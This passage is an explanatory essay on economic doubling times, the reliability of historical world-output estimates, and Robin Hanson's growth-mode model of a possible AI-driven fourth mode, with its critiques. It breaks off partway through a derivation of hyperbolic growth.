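# Economic doubling times and transformative AI as a new mode of production

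## Doubling times and how world output is estimated

The doubling time of an economy is the number of years its output takes to double. Economists usually report growth as a percentage per year, but doubling times are easier to compare across long stretches of history, where the percentages are very small. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that has published long studies of growth and AI, estimates that the world economy now doubles every 20 to 30 years. Ten thousand years ago, the doubling time was around 3,000 years, though estimates for that period are very uncertain.

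Some writers on artificial intelligence use doubling times to express how much advanced AI would matter. They compare it with the changes from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, and ask whether AI could shorten the doubling time again, perhaps to a few years or less. AI that brings about a transition on that scale or larger is called transformative AI. Many economists are sceptical of such fast growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Growth rates alone also do not show whether AI would amount to a new mode of production, meaning a change in a society's main inputs, its techniques and who controls them. The arguments about speed all use the same arithmetic, and most rely on the same few historical tables.

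### The arithmetic of doubling

Write g for the annual growth rate as a fraction, so that 3% is 0.03. An economy of size Y has size Y × (1 + g) after one year and Y × (1 + g)^T after T years. It has doubled when

(1 + g)^T = 2.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives T × ln(1 + g) = ln 2, and therefore

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

Dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time in years, because ln 2 is about 0.693 and ln(1 + g) is close to g when the growth rate g is small. The shortcut works well at 3% growth, where it gives 23 years, but at 100% it gives 0.7 years when the true answer is one year.

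| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0763% | 909 years | 1.01 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 8.1 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 |

The right-hand column matters because people have poor intuitions about growth rates. Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer the world will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that this implies. Doubling output in that time would be a remarkable change, but it requires growth of only 4.7% a year. A tenfold rise over the same period requires 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make the economy a hundred times its original size.

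They add that growth is unlikely to jump overnight, and a slow start raises the rate required later. Suppose growth stays at 2% a year for the first five years. Output is then 10% higher, and it must grow 6.1% a year for the next ten years to reach double its starting level by year 15. The tenfold rise would require growth of nearly 25% a year over the same ten years.

Growth is exponential when g stays constant, so that every doubling takes the same time. An economy that grows by 0.01% a year for ten thousand years is growing exponentially, even though in everyday speech the word means little more than "fast". At a constant 3% a year, output doubles a little over four times in a century, a nineteenfold increase. This growth appears as a sharply rising curve on an ordinary chart and as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale. Growth is superexponential when g rises and each doubling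 takes less time than the one before, for example 400 years, then 200, then 100. It curves upwards even on the logarithmic chart.

### What gross world product measures

World output here means gross world product (GWP), the global counterpart of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). It is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Because money spent on output becomes somebody's income, GWP also equals world population multiplied by average income. For most of history, GWP can only be estimated this way.

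GWP can therefore double because the population doubles at the same average income, or because average income doubles with the same population. A short doubling time for total output doesn't guarantee that people are getting richer quickly. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, the economic historian Angus Maddison (2003) estimated that world output grew 0.32% a year between 1500 and 1820, a doubling time of about 217 years. Population grew 0.27% a year, which leaves roughly 0.05% for income per head. Maddison calls growth before 1820 "largely extensive", meaning that it came from more people and more land in use, with little gain for the average person. Between 1950 and 1973, output grew 4.90% a year and doubled in 14.5 years. Population growth accounted for 1.93 percentage points of this, and income per head grew about 2.9% a year.

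Adding up output across countries and centuries also requires a common unit. Market exchange rates are unsuitable because a dollar changed into rupees buys more in India than a dollar buys in the United States. Researchers therefore use international dollars, a notional currency with the same purchasing power everywhere, fixed to the prices of a reference year such as 1990 or 2021.

### The last two centuries

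Estimates of world output for recent decades are based on national accounts, the official statistics of what each country produces. By Maddison's count, only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War, and nobody had agreed on rules to make them comparable. Economic historians have since reconstructed accounts for many more countries. Maddison spent decades collecting their results. He started from each country's level of income in 1990 and used its growth to work backwards.

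The long-run series in current use, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, combines three sources. It uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards, extends them back to 1820 with growth rates from the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, and then back to year 1 with growth rates from the last database Maddison published. Every estimate before 1990 therefore depends on the 1990 level. The choice of reference year for comparing countries also affects estimates of historical incomes considerably. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) examines the biases that three such choices introduce.

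Maddison warned that for the centuries before about 1820, the documentation is weaker and estimates involve more conjecture. To estimate income, he relied on clues such as the share of people living in towns of more than 10,000, because a country that can feed more townspeople must have a growing farm surplus. Between 1000 and 1800, that share rose from almost zero to 10.6% in western Europe, but only from 3% to 3.8% in China. The Maddison Project's latest release includes income estimates for 13 countries that reach back before the Industrial Revolution. According to GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), a summary from the Groningen research centre that hosts the data, the release shows pockets of growth before 1820 but no acceleration of the world economy until after that year.

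### De Long's million-year series

Claims about the doubling time of a foraging or farming economy depend on estimates of output in the distant past, and most of these come from one short paper. J. Bradford De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present*, multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per head to get output for dates back to one million BC. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a succession of steady growth rates to a modified version of the series, and others have fitted continuously accelerating curves to it.

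De Long took the population figures from Kremer (1993). *Population Growth and Technological Change* compiled them from older works, mainly the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978) for 10,000 BC to 1900, and the United Nations after that. The three oldest figures are from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, who guessed a population density and multiplied it by the inhabited area. For 300,000 BC, Deevey assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres, which gives one million people.

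Income was harder to estimate. De Long had Maddison's estimates for the years since 1820, and noticed that until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when world income per head was higher. One extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per head, in 1990 international dollars. De Long assumed that the same relationship held earlier and used it to estimate income from population growth. Because population grew very slowly before 1500, the resulting incomes are low, between $331 and $530 per head at every date from one million BC to 1400. An alternative version of the series holds income per head constant before 1500.

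De Long also published the results with and without an adjustment for new goods. Maddison's method values the past at recent prices and ignores the fact that nobody in 1800 could buy antibiotics or a telephone at any price. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of present spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth of income since then by four, a step he calls somewhat arbitrary. This adds two doublings between 1800 and 2000, which shortens the average doubling time of output over that period from 34 years to 25. Writers on long-run growth tend to use the unadjusted version, which De Long labels "ex-Nordhaus" after the economist William Nordhaus, and all the calculations below use it too. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives a good reason to leave the adjustment out: goods also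 improved and multiplied between 800 and 1800, and nobody knows by how much.

### Why population can stand in for output

In a Malthusian economy, extra output feeds more people and income per head stays roughly constant, so total income can be estimated from population. This method would not work today, when the richest countries have some of the lowest birth rates.

Kremer models output as Y = A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α is less than one because land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less than the last. Income per head is then A × p^(α − 1), which falls as population rises. Population grows when income per head is above the level at which births and deaths balance, and shrinks when it is below that level.

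Suppose an invention doubles A. At first everyone is twice as rich. People then raise more surviving children, and as more people share the same land, income per head falls back to where it started. If land's share of output is one third, which Kremer considers a generous figure, α is two thirds and population has to rise eightfold before income returns to its original level (8 to the power of −1/3 is one half). Output has then also risen eightfold. In such an economy output and population grow at the same rate in the long run, so population multiplied by the constant "subsistence" income per head gives a fair estimate of GWP.

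In Equitable Growth's reprint of *Estimates of World GDP* (2014), De Long returned to the question of what the pre-industrial world was like, admitting that "we can make data up out of thin air" from population growth. With plentiful food, European settlers in the Americas roughly doubled their numbers every generation, growing about 2.5% a year. World population between 5000 BC and 1345 grew at an average of 0.07% a year, doubling in about 990 years instead of 28. De Long concludes that scarcity held numbers down. Skeletons are consistent with this, since by De Long's account pre-industrial men averaged some 63 inches (160 cm), against 69 inches today, which suggests that they were badly fed as children.

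This is a strong argument that incomes hovered around a constant level, but a weaker one for any particular level in dollars. The economic historian Gregory Clark, reviewing Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy*, calls Maddison's pre-1820 numbers "fictions". Maddison put subsistence at $400 a year without explaining why. Clark calculates that this buys about 1,500 kilocalories of bread a day and nothing else, whereas anthropologists have recorded a median of 2,340 kilocalories among surviving hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators, much of it from expensive meat. The skeletons Clark cites are also taller than De Long's, with a median male height of 166 cm for societies before AD 1000.

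The dollar figure chosen for subsistence income hardly affects doubling times within the Malthusian period, because if income was constant, its level multiplies output in the first and last years equally and cancels out. The choice does affect comparisons that extend into the period of better data. Clark points out that with subsistence at $700, there would have been no growth in income per head between year 1 and 1820. Applied to Maddison's population figures, that change lengthens the average doubling time of world output over those centuries from about 660 years to about 860.

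De Long's main series has a different weakness, because it assumes that income rises and falls with population growth. Roodman objects that this relationship is drawn from 1820 to 1940, when the world was leaving the Malthusian condition, and may not hold for the millennia before. Maddison's independent estimates of income, published later, move in the opposite direction. Between year 1 and the year 1000, income per head rises from $404 to $494 in De Long's series but falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's. Roodman's own series takes Maddison's figures as fixed points and assumes $400 for 10,000 BC and earlier, so Clark's complaint still applies to it.

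### The doublings since year 1

De Long puts world output in year 1 at $68.65 billion. If output grew steadily between the dates in the table, it then doubled as follows.

| Output reached (billion 1990 dollars) | Year | Years taken to double |
|---|---|---|
| 137 | 1041 | 1,040 |
| 275 | 1585 | 544 |
| 549 | 1773 | 188 |
| 1,098 | 1863 | 90 |
| 2,197 | 1904 | 41 |
| 4,394 | 1942 | 38 |
| 8,787 | 1961 | 19 |
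| 17,574 | 1976 | 15 |
| 35,149 | 1997 | 21 |

Each of eight consecutive doublings took less time than the one before, so growth was superexponential. Under exponential growth, the doubling time would have been the same in every row. The decline was uneven: the doubling time fell by nearly two thirds between the second and third rows, but barely changed between 1904 and 1942, a period that included a world war and a depression.

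The doubling time lengthened after about 1975. The last doubling in De Long's series took 21 years, six more than the one before, though De Long was writing in 1998, so the final row depends partly on a projection for 2000. Maddison's figures also show growth slowing, from 4.90% a year in 1950–1973 to 3.05% in 1973–2001, which lengthens the doubling time from 14.5 years to 23. Roodman finds that GWP doubled again in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, faster than the previous doubling but slower than the one that ended in 1976. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis of De Long's series by a research group that studies the future of AI, describes growth rates that span five orders of magnitude over the whole record, with an acceleration that slowed during the twentieth century and reversed in its last decades.

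The early rows are much less reliable than the later ones. In De Long's table, output passes $137 billion around 1041, falls back during the thirteenth century, and passes that level again around 1324. Counting from the second crossing instead of the first shortens the next doubling time from 544 years to about 260.

### How far the early figures can move

The population estimates used to calculate world output agree with one another, which makes them look more reliable than they are. De Long noted that this agreement does not make them correct. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (Newberry, 2023) traces the sources of the main datasets and finds that very few, if any, are independent, because authors adjust earlier authors' numbers. Some figures in recent tables are 40 to 100 years old. McEvedy and Jones, whose figures many others use, based their estimate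 for the period before 10,000 BC partly on the population density of gorillas, and joked that now and then they had "pulled figures out of the sky". Newberry judges the quality of all long-run population estimates to be surprisingly poor. HYDE, a widely used database of historical population and land use, gives an uncertainty of ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700 and ±75% for year 1.

Published estimates for some dates differ widely. In a U.S. Census Bureau table, estimates of world population in year 1 range from 170 million to 400 million. De Long's source gives the lowest figure, and the demographer Jean-Noël Biraben gives 255 million, 1.5 times as many. Maddison's estimate of total output in year 1, $102.6 billion, is also about 1.5 times De Long's.

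A 1.5-fold difference in estimated output for year 1 greatly changes the growth rates, even though it may seem tolerable for a date two thousand years ago. The table below keeps De Long's estimates for 1000 BC ($23.55 billion) and the year 1000 ($131 billion) and changes only the figure for year 1.

| Output in year 1 (billion dollars) | Growth per year, 1000 BC to year 1 | Doubling time | Growth per year, year 1 to 1000 | Doubling time |
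|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.8 (De Long ÷ 1.5) | 0.066% | 1,040 years | 0.105% | 660 years |
| 68.65 (De Long) | 0.107% | 650 years | 0.065% | 1,070 years |
| 103.0 (De Long × 1.5) | 0.148% | 470 years | 0.024% | 2,880 years |

Raising the estimate for year 1 makes earlier growth look faster and later growth look slower, so an error in it counts twice in a comparison of the two periods. With De Long's figure, growth slowed by about two fifths after year 1. With the higher figure, it fell to a sixth of its former rate, and with the lower one, it sped up. The range of expert estimates is therefore too wide to show whether the world economy was accelerating in antiquity.

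Maddison's complete series puts world output in the year 1000 at $116.8 billion, only 14% above its level in year 1. At that pace, output takes about 5,350 years to double, five times as long as on De Long's figures for the same millennium. Output in Maddison's series first reaches twice its year 1 level around 1370, compared with 1041 in De Long's.

Errors affect modern growth rates much less, because the errors are smaller and output grows much more over a given period. Raising the estimate of output in 1900 by 5%, the margin of error that HYDE's compilers give for population, lengthens the average doubling time for 1900–1950 from 36 years to 38. The contrast between an economy that took many centuries to double and one that takes a few decades holds under any of these revisions, but comparisons between pre-industrial periods do not, which is why some economists doubt that the data can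 decide between rival models of how growth sped up.

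## Growth modes: history as a sequence of steady growth rates

Doubling times that shrink over the centuries could reflect continuously accelerating growth, or a few switches from one steady growth rate to a much faster one, each slow enough to look gradual. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, developed the second reading in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He uses "growth mode" to mean a period in which one way of producing dominates and output grows at a roughly steady rate. He counts three so far (hunting, farming and industry) and extends the pattern to a fourth, in which the world economy would double about every two weeks.

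The paper went through several drafts with different figures. The data, both models and the sample dates below come from the May 2000 draft.

### Fitting a sum of exponentials

Hanson started from De Long's series but replaced Deevey's three guesses for the period before 10,000 BC with two newer estimates: about ten thousand people in two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Only these two of the resulting 54 data points are from before 10,000 BC, so the steady growth of the hunting mode is largely an assumption. The genetic study behind the oldest figure found only that exponential growth over that period could not be rejected.

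Hanson also used De Long's preferred version of the series, which includes the fourfold allowance for new kinds of goods. In that version, output rises 37-fold between 1900 and 2000, compared with 18.7-fold without the allowance. Between 1950 and 2000, output doubles every 15.0 years with the allowance and every 17.7 years without it, so Hanson's modern doubling times are somewhat shorter than those in the table of doublings since year 1.

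The simpler of the two models treats each mode as an exponential curve and adds the curves together. The faster mode starts from almost nothing, eventually overtakes the much larger slow mode, and from then on sets the growth rate of the total. Hanson chose the starting sizes and growth rates that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output. Four exponentials gave an average error of 1.8%, and three gave a visibly worse fit. The best hyperbolic curve, in which growth accelerates continuously, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

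| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Halvings of the doubling time | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| ?? | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 | more than 6.3 |

The fourth column compares each mode with the one before it. Farming's 8.1 halvings mean it grew about 270 (2^8.1) times as fast as hunting.

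The first row covers the growth of animal brains rather than an economy. In the fossil record, the mass of the largest animal doubled roughly every 70 million years and brain size relative to body size every 50 million, which together imply that the largest brain doubled every 34 million years. Hanson includes this row because a human economy could not begin without a land animal that had hands and a large enough brain, but he concedes that brain growth is not obviously growth in output.

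The question marks are Hanson's. No obvious period of history corresponds to a mode with a 58-year doubling time, and Hanson suspects this mode appears only because a plain sum can't describe a transition as slow as the one from farming to industry.

### Letting the modes blend

To get rid of the unexplained mode, Hanson replaced the sum with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, a formula economists use for combining inputs that can partly replace one another:

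C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and the power a controls how suddenly the economy switches from one to the other. With a = 1, the formula is the sum x + y. As a grows large, C approaches the larger of x and y, so the economy jumps from the old growth rate to the new one when the curves cross.

The effect of a is easiest to see in the growth rate of the total. If x grows at rate g_x and y at rate g_y, then differentiating the logarithm of C gives

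growth of C = (x^a × g_x + y^a × g_y) / (x^a + y^a).

This is a weighted average of the two growth rates, and a determines how strongly the weights respond to size. When the new mode is ten times as large as the old one, its growth rate has 99.6% of the weight if a = 2.4, 91% if a = 1, and only 55% if a = 0.094. In the limit where a is zero, the weights stay at one half each however large the new mode becomes, and the transition never finishes.

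For three modes, Hanson nests the formula: hunting and farming combine with one power, and industry then joins the result with another.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Halvings of the doubling time | Doublings of output | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 | – |
| Hunters | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
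| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Hanson prefers the CES model. It has eight adjustable parameters, as many as the sum of four exponentials, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller, with an average error of 1.7%. The fit is only slightly better, but the two models describe the modern world very differently. In the sum of exponentials, industry doubles output every 15 years and has dominated since 1903. In the CES model, industry's own doubling time is 6.3 years, and the world was only halfway into the transition in 2020.

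### Why farming arrived sharply and industry gradually

The two fitted powers imply that the transition to farming was much more abrupt than the transition to industry, relative to the doubling time of the preceding mode. Under Hanson's parameters, the weight on farming's growth rate took about 2,400 years to climb from 10% to 90%, only about 1% of the time hunters needed to double their output. The weight on industry's growth rate took about 430 years, almost half of a farming doubling time.

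Hanson explains the difference by what the modes competed for. Farmers and hunters needed the same land and labour, so farming mostly replaced hunting. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming. Hanson calls modes complements when a is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. This is looser than the textbook usage, in which two inputs are complements only if a is negative.

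Hanson points out a problem with this explanation. If industry's contribution did not overtake the older one until 2020, "farming" has to cover much of what offices and factories did in the twentieth century. Hanson therefore looked for something that was already growing at the new rate before the transition. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. Hanson takes this as weak evidence that the new mode is really the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists.

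Hanson's simplest explanation for why the economy did not grow this fast earlier is that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a minimum size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, people in a larger economy make more attempts to find a new mode.

### A fast sector inside a slow economy

In Hanson's interpretation, the economy has an old sector and a new one, and the new sector keeps its own growth rate even after it dominates. Suppose total output starts at 100, and the new sector makes up 1% of it and doubles every year while everything else grows 3% a year. Adding the two sectors gives the following.

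| Year | Old sector | New sector | Total | Growth of total | New sector's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 | – | 1% |
| 1 | 102 | 2 | 104 | 4.0% | 2% |
| 2 | 105 | 4 | 109 | 4.9% | 4% |
| 3 | 108 | 8 | 116 | 6.6% | 7% |
| 4 | 111 | 16 | 127 | 9.7% | 13% |
| 5 | 115 | 32 | 147 | 15% | 22% |
| 6 | 118 | 64 | 182 | 24% | 35% |
| 7 | 122 | 128 | 250 | 37% | 51% |
| 8 | 125 | 256 | 381 | 53% | 67% |
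| 9 | 129 | 512 | 641 | 68% | 80% |
| 10 | 133 | 1,024 | 1,157 | 80% | 89% |

Each year's growth rate is 3% plus 97 percentage points times the new sector's share of output at the start of that year. For the first two or three years, the acceleration could be mistaken for a boom. By year 7 the new sector is half the economy, and total growth then approaches the new sector's rate of 100%. Seven years before the table begins, the new sector would have made up about 0.01% of output, too little to show in any growth statistic. This is why Hanson expects a new mode to exist in small quantities well before it affects total growth.

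A new sector starts a new growth mode only if it keeps doubling as it gets large. Many industries have grown at such rates from a small base, but Hanson acknowledges that they almost always slow down because the size of the whole economy comes to limit them. A sector that is 0.01% of output can double by drawing workers, energy and customers from elsewhere, but one that is 35% of output can't do so for much longer. In the rare cases that become new growth modes, the fast sector changes the rest of the economy enough to keep doubling.

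The example also assumes the two sectors don't interact. If they blended as gradually as farming and industry did in Hanson's fit, with a power of 0.094, and total growth again started at 4%, growth would take about 74 years instead of seven to get halfway to the new sector's rate.

### Extrapolating to a fourth mode

To forecast a future mode, Hanson has to assume that it will resemble past ones. He assumes that two quantities come from fixed distributions: how much the doubling time shrinks at each transition, and how many times output doubles before the next transition. Past values are therefore samples of what the next values might be.

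Output doubled every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years (329 weeks) under industry, which is 144 times as fast. If the next growth mode were faster than industry by the same factor, output would double every 2.3 weeks. The other two speed-ups in the CES table give 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The sum of four exponentials gives a much wider range for the next doubling time. Its four past speed-ups imply 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, so the longest is 80 times the shortest. Both models fit the same data almost equally well, so the other model's narrower range comes from the choice of model.

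The same method gives sample dates for when the next mode would arrive:

| What stays similar across modes | If like earlier economic modes | If like brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of output, sum model | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| Doublings of output, CES model | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| Doublings of the mode's own term while it dominates, CES model | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

The result also depends on which industrial doubling time is used. The two-week figure extrapolates from the industrial mode's full growth rate, which the world has never reached in the CES model. If the industrial doubling time is instead set to 19 years, the length of the latest doubling, industry grows only 48 times as fast as farming, and another 48-fold speed-up gives a doubling time of about five months. That would still be extraordinary, but it is about ten times as long as Hanson's longest CES estimate.

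Hanson also described how such a transition would look to people living through it, in an essay that Hal Finney reposted to a mailing list as *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004). His year-by-year illustration assumes a transition as gradual as the one to industry. World growth is 6% in 2039 and 2040, and the increase in 2041 is no larger than a normal fluctuation. Growth then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. The 6% starting rate is itself a forecast from the CES model and is well above any recent world average.

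### How the forecast changed between versions

Hanson changed the predicted speed as he revised the work. He announced the earliest version to a mailing list in June 1998, with a next doubling time of between one month and four years (Hanson, 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*). The abstract he circulated in April 2000 gave a doubling time of "weeks, not years" and called such a mode likely within a century (Hanson, 2000, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*). The abstract of the later draft has "days, not years", but claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" this. *A note on historical economic growth* (Karnofsky, 2021) quotes the body of a later version, in which the figure is roughly two weeks or less and the economy "could" see the change, where the May 2000 draft had "will likely". Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives a range of a week to a month.

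| Version | Next doubling time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Mailing list, June 1998 | 1 month to 4 years | within about 50 years |
| Draft abstract, April 2000 | weeks | within a century |
| Draft of May 2000, sum model | 0.05 to 4 years | 2032, 2066 or 2162, with 1963 already past |
| Draft of May 2000, CES model | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 2067 to 2120, with 1976 and 1996 already past |
| Later draft | days, or about two weeks at most | within a century |
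| Essay, 2004 | 7 to 16 days | within about 70 years |
| Magazine article, 2008 | a week to a month | already overdue, or by about 2075 |

The 2008 range of a week to a month doesn't follow from the numbers given with it. Hanson writes that the economy doubles about every 15 years and that past transitions sped growth up by a factor of 60 to 250. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Dividing the older industrial doubling time of six years, which the article does not mention, gives roughly a week to a month.

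More recent versions of the argument tend to be milder. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* puts annual growth at less than a hundredth of a per cent in the stone age, a fraction of a per cent in the agricultural age and single digits in the industrial age, and infers that a fourth age would bring sustained double-digit growth. The economy would then double in years rather than weeks. This assumes a smaller jump than the one from farming to industry, when growth rose about 40-fold, from 0.0763% to 3% a year. Another 40-fold increase would take it to around 120%.

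### Testing the model against growth since 1900

Hanson tested both models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with what followed. The sum of four exponentials gave a 35-fold rise in output between 1900 and 2000, against 37-fold in the data. The CES model gave only 22-fold. Its estimate of industry's doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, but it put the middle of the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that the model's growth rates are more reliable than its dates.

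The sum model's result is impressive, but Hanson had seen the whole series before deciding to use exponentials and choosing how many, so the twentieth century wasn't entirely new to the model. The 37-fold rise also includes De Long's allowance for new goods, which is a rough guess. The two-week forecast comes from Hanson's preferred model, which did worse than the sum model. The sum model is compatible with a next doubling time of four years.

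The years since 2000 provide a second test of the CES model. In the model, the industrial transition was still under way, so growth should have kept rising. Hanson's parameters imply that growth rises from 5.1% a year in 2000 to 5.9% in 2026, shortening the doubling time from about 14 years to about 12. Output should have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but according to Open Philanthropy it doubled, to $74 trillion. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* cites World Bank figures that put average growth between 2015 and 2022 at 2.65% a year, a doubling time of 26 years, though the pandemic recession lowers that average.

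Part of the gap comes from the data, because official figures don't adjust for new goods as much as De Long does. Adding his adjustment (two doublings every two centuries) shortens the 19-year doubling time to 16 years and the 26-year one to 21. Both are still longer than the model implies, and so far the doubling time has lengthened instead of falling toward the predicted 6.3 years.

In the 2004 essay, Hanson describes the economy as still "slowly approaching" a doubling time of about six years. He seems to have dropped this claim by 2008, when he describes a new steady doubling time of about 15 years in IEEE Spectrum and says that Maddison's data offer little support for the idea that growth has recently been accelerating.

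The sample dates are harder to evaluate. Three of them had passed before Hanson published the draft, because industry had already doubled output more times than some earlier modes did. In 2008 Hanson counted nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. If the number of doublings is similar across modes, a transition is "already overdue". If industry instead doubles output sixteen times, as many times as brain size doubled, the transition comes in about 2075. Because the dates range from 1963 to 2162, the absence of a new mode so far counts only slightly against the theory.

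### Testing the model against archaeology

In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson turned to prehistory for evidence. Many archaeologists had believed that human behaviour changed abruptly about 50,000 years ago, in a "creative explosion" of art and tools. Such a change would be a problem for Hanson's theory, which treats the whole hunting period as one steady growth mode. He predicted that growth accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming reached nearly full speed about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900.

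The findings Hanson cites favour gradual change. The anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that modern behaviour goes back some 300,000 years in Africa. A study of South African stone tools dated stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and excavators in Jordan found a 20,000-year-old settlement full of objects typical of much later farming villages.

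This evidence counts against a sudden jump 50,000 years ago, but it doesn't favour growth modes over continuous acceleration, which would also produce gradual change. The prediction also differs from the model Hanson fitted in 2000, in which farming arrived sharply and did not double the hunters' growth rate until about 7900 BC. In the blog post, Hanson instead assumes that the transitions to farming and to industry were similarly smooth. The archaeology therefore supports a revised theory, and if the revision is right, the power of 2.4 in the original table is wrong.

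One reader of the post complained that a change "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, because anyone who remembered the prediction would be dead by the time it could be proved wrong.

### Generalising from a few transitions

The past contains only two transitions between economic growth modes. Hanson gets a third by counting the change from brain growth to human hunting, which compares the size of animals' brains with the size of an economy. The close agreement among the CES estimates (1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks) comes from these three transitions. Without the brain comparison, only two remain, which is too few to estimate the spread of a distribution with any confidence.

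In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz makes this objection to a forecast by Ege Erdil that relies on the same two transitions. Holtz suspects that people call them "phase shifts" to convince themselves that some simple law lies behind them, and asks why there should be a series at all. Erdil agrees that there may not be one. But the present growth rate isn't guaranteed to last forever either, and a forecaster needs some model of how often growth has changed.

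*The Outside View Isn't Magic* adds two objections. First, the pattern could be a coincidence because there are so few data points, and choosing which events to include makes coincidence more likely. Second, each transition has a reasonably good explanation in its own time and place, which leaves less reason to look for a common cause. A commenter on the post replied that an event can have a local explanation and still belong to a general pattern. Another noted that Hanson's book *The Age of Em* suggests the last three transitions may all have come from changes in how innovations spread. If confirmed, this would strengthen Hanson's case considerably by giving a reason to expect the pattern to continue.

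Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made the argument about causes in a debate with Hanson. *The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky, 2008) objects that Hanson extends a trend without knowing what caused it, through a change that may replace that cause. House prices also rose steadily for a long time and then fell. Yudkowsky later objected, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, that the choice of comparison determines the answer. Hanson compares self-improving AI with farming and industry, but Yudkowsky would compare it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. A sceptic could compare it with failed prophecies of the end of the world.

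Hanson replied that the case had never rested on this projection alone. The 2004 essay and the 2008 article also offer a mechanism, in which machines that can do nearly all human tasks remove the limit that slow population growth places on the economy. But in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) estimated from historical trends that a switch to very fast growth was about a century and a half away, and asked whether a new technology could bring it sooner. Finney quoted Hanson's answer that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very widely useful technologies such as the computer, so a single one is unlikely to produce a quick jump. Finney asked how Hanson could reconcile this with doubling times of a week or two.

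Yudkowsky had also asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of exponentials stopped. Hanson gave a probability of between one quarter and one half that the series would not continue roughly as before. Karnofsky thinks growth probably did accelerate continuously, but he takes a similar view of the extrapolation. He writes in *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern in their timing or speed, and that Hanson's figures are a reasonable best guess at what happens if they do.

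## Accelerating growth without separate modes

Hanson's growth modes give each way of producing its own steady growth rate. The rival model has no modes. It makes an economy's growth rate depend on the economy's size, and uses one equation with two constants for everything from the first farmers to the present:

growth rate of y = s × y^B.

Here y is output, s sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, output grows exponentially at rate s. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, so each doubling takes less time than the last. This is hyperbolic growth, and it implies that output becomes infinite at a finite date.

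### Why output reaches infinity

The growth rate is the yearly change in output, dy/dt, divided by output, so the equation is equivalent to

dy/dt = s × y^(1 + B).

The easiest way to solve it is to switch to a new variable, x = y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows. The chain rule gives

dx/dt = −B × y^(−B − 1) × dy/dt = −sB.

The powers of y cancel, so x falls by the same amount every year. If output starts at y₀, then x equals y₀^(−B) − sBt after t years, and converting x back into output gives

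y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B).

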